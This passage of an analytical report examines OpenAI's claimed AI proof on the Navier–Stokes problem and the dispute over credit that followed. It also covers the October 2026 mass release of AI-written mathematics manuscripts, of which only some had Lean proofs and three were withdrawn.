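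### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that they can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning a flow that starts smooth can break down. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a write-up and a Lean proof.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's timeline. The agents, copies of the model working in parallel, reached the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. That left human experts around two days before publication, very little time to read a proof of this importance, and the case for its correctness depended on Lean from the start.

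Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after rumours of their success. Buckmaster asked the company whether it had trained its model on the Codex sessions that held all their drafts. He says that staff told him the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as adding, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

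OpenAI first said that it had not accessed the pair's data to solve the problem. It said de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next evening, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training.

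Both statements can be true, because the denial covers only two months of a much longer project, though those months include the breakthrough. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its 21 September post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The dates alone therefore cannot rule out an influence, and outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI says about its training data. Mathematicians can, however, test a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he wrote that, now that OpenAI could see the pair's work, the two approaches "appear to be different".

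OpenAI's conduct in the authorship dispute is harder to defend. According to Willison, OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write a paper about its result, but refused to invite Alpöge because he worked for a competitor. Axios reports Buckmaster's allegation that Bubeck pushed to exclude Alpöge. Buckmaster and Alpöge had no claim to authorship if neither had contributed to OpenAI's proof, but an offer meant to recognise their parallel work should have gone to both. Buckmaster was more generous with credit, and said that Luis Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for earlier work with Diego Córdoba that Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on.

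Nobody in the dispute says that OpenAI's result was old or wrong, so none of this repeats the mistake of October 2025. The company also did better than in August on one point, because its post already included a section on concurrent work on the first day.

### The mass release of October 2026

OpenAI's post of 21 September comes closest to explaining why the company changed its procedure. In it, OpenAI introduces an independent advisory group of mathematicians, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to guide how it reviews and communicates results. OpenAI gives the speed of progress as its reason and does not cite an earlier mistake. It writes that its new model had by then solved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that this pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians, who had begun to discuss how to inform the field.

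The group's advice shaped the release of 6 October 2026, which covered 372 problems in 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with rules for revising and citing the papers. The wording was restrained, starting with the word "progress" in the title. According to a count by Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

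The checking was less complete than in August. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, OpenAI had Lean proofs of the main results of 300 out of 719 manuscripts (42 per cent), leaving 419 without one. Leech and colleagues apply the 42 per cent figure to the 372 problems, but it is almost certainly a share of the manuscripts. Because many problems have more than one manuscript, the share of problems with a complete Lean proof could be higher or lower.

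The total of 719 excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. A full Lean proof would very probably have exposed the error before publication.

The withdrawal of three papers out of 722 (0.4 per cent) is a poor guide to how many errors remain, because people had had only a day to read them. OpenAI handled the correction well, recording the withdrawal and the reason for it in a public history file. In October 2025, by contrast, Weil and Bubeck had deleted their posts, and in August the company had reworded its announcement without saying so.

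The sign error also shows how one mistake can spread through such a collection. In another manuscript, the model answers a famous question with a 62-page proof that no algorithm can always decide whether an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other new papers from the same release. A serious gap in either paper would invalidate the proof.

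At the other extreme, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has a complete Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the relevant function, so a mismatch with the intended theorem would be hard to miss. OpenAI published both papers on the same day, but readers have far more reason to trust this one.

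Most mathematicians who want to use the results have to work out for themselves where a paper falls on this range. Kevin Buzzard, who had found the errors in the first Lean version of the unit distance disproof, described the choice as reading work that may be wrong, waiting for others to read it, or waiting for a Lean proof. Signal Desk adds that several researchers found that the papers did not consistently match their Lean statements, and that Brendan Hassett of Brown University could make little sense of the write-up he knew best when he read it quickly. In May, by contrast, readers had a four-page proof that nine mathematicians had written for other people to follow.

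The release was more open in some respects. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, which it had withheld in May and August, and estimated that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. It still did not name the model or list the problems the model had failed to solve. The advisory group had warned that such releases could become a marketing tool, and these omissions make that concern harder to dismiss.

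OpenAI promised to improve the citations in future releases. The promise is welcome, but by making it OpenAI also conceded that the citations still needed work two months after Miller's complaint and more than four months after Wood's.
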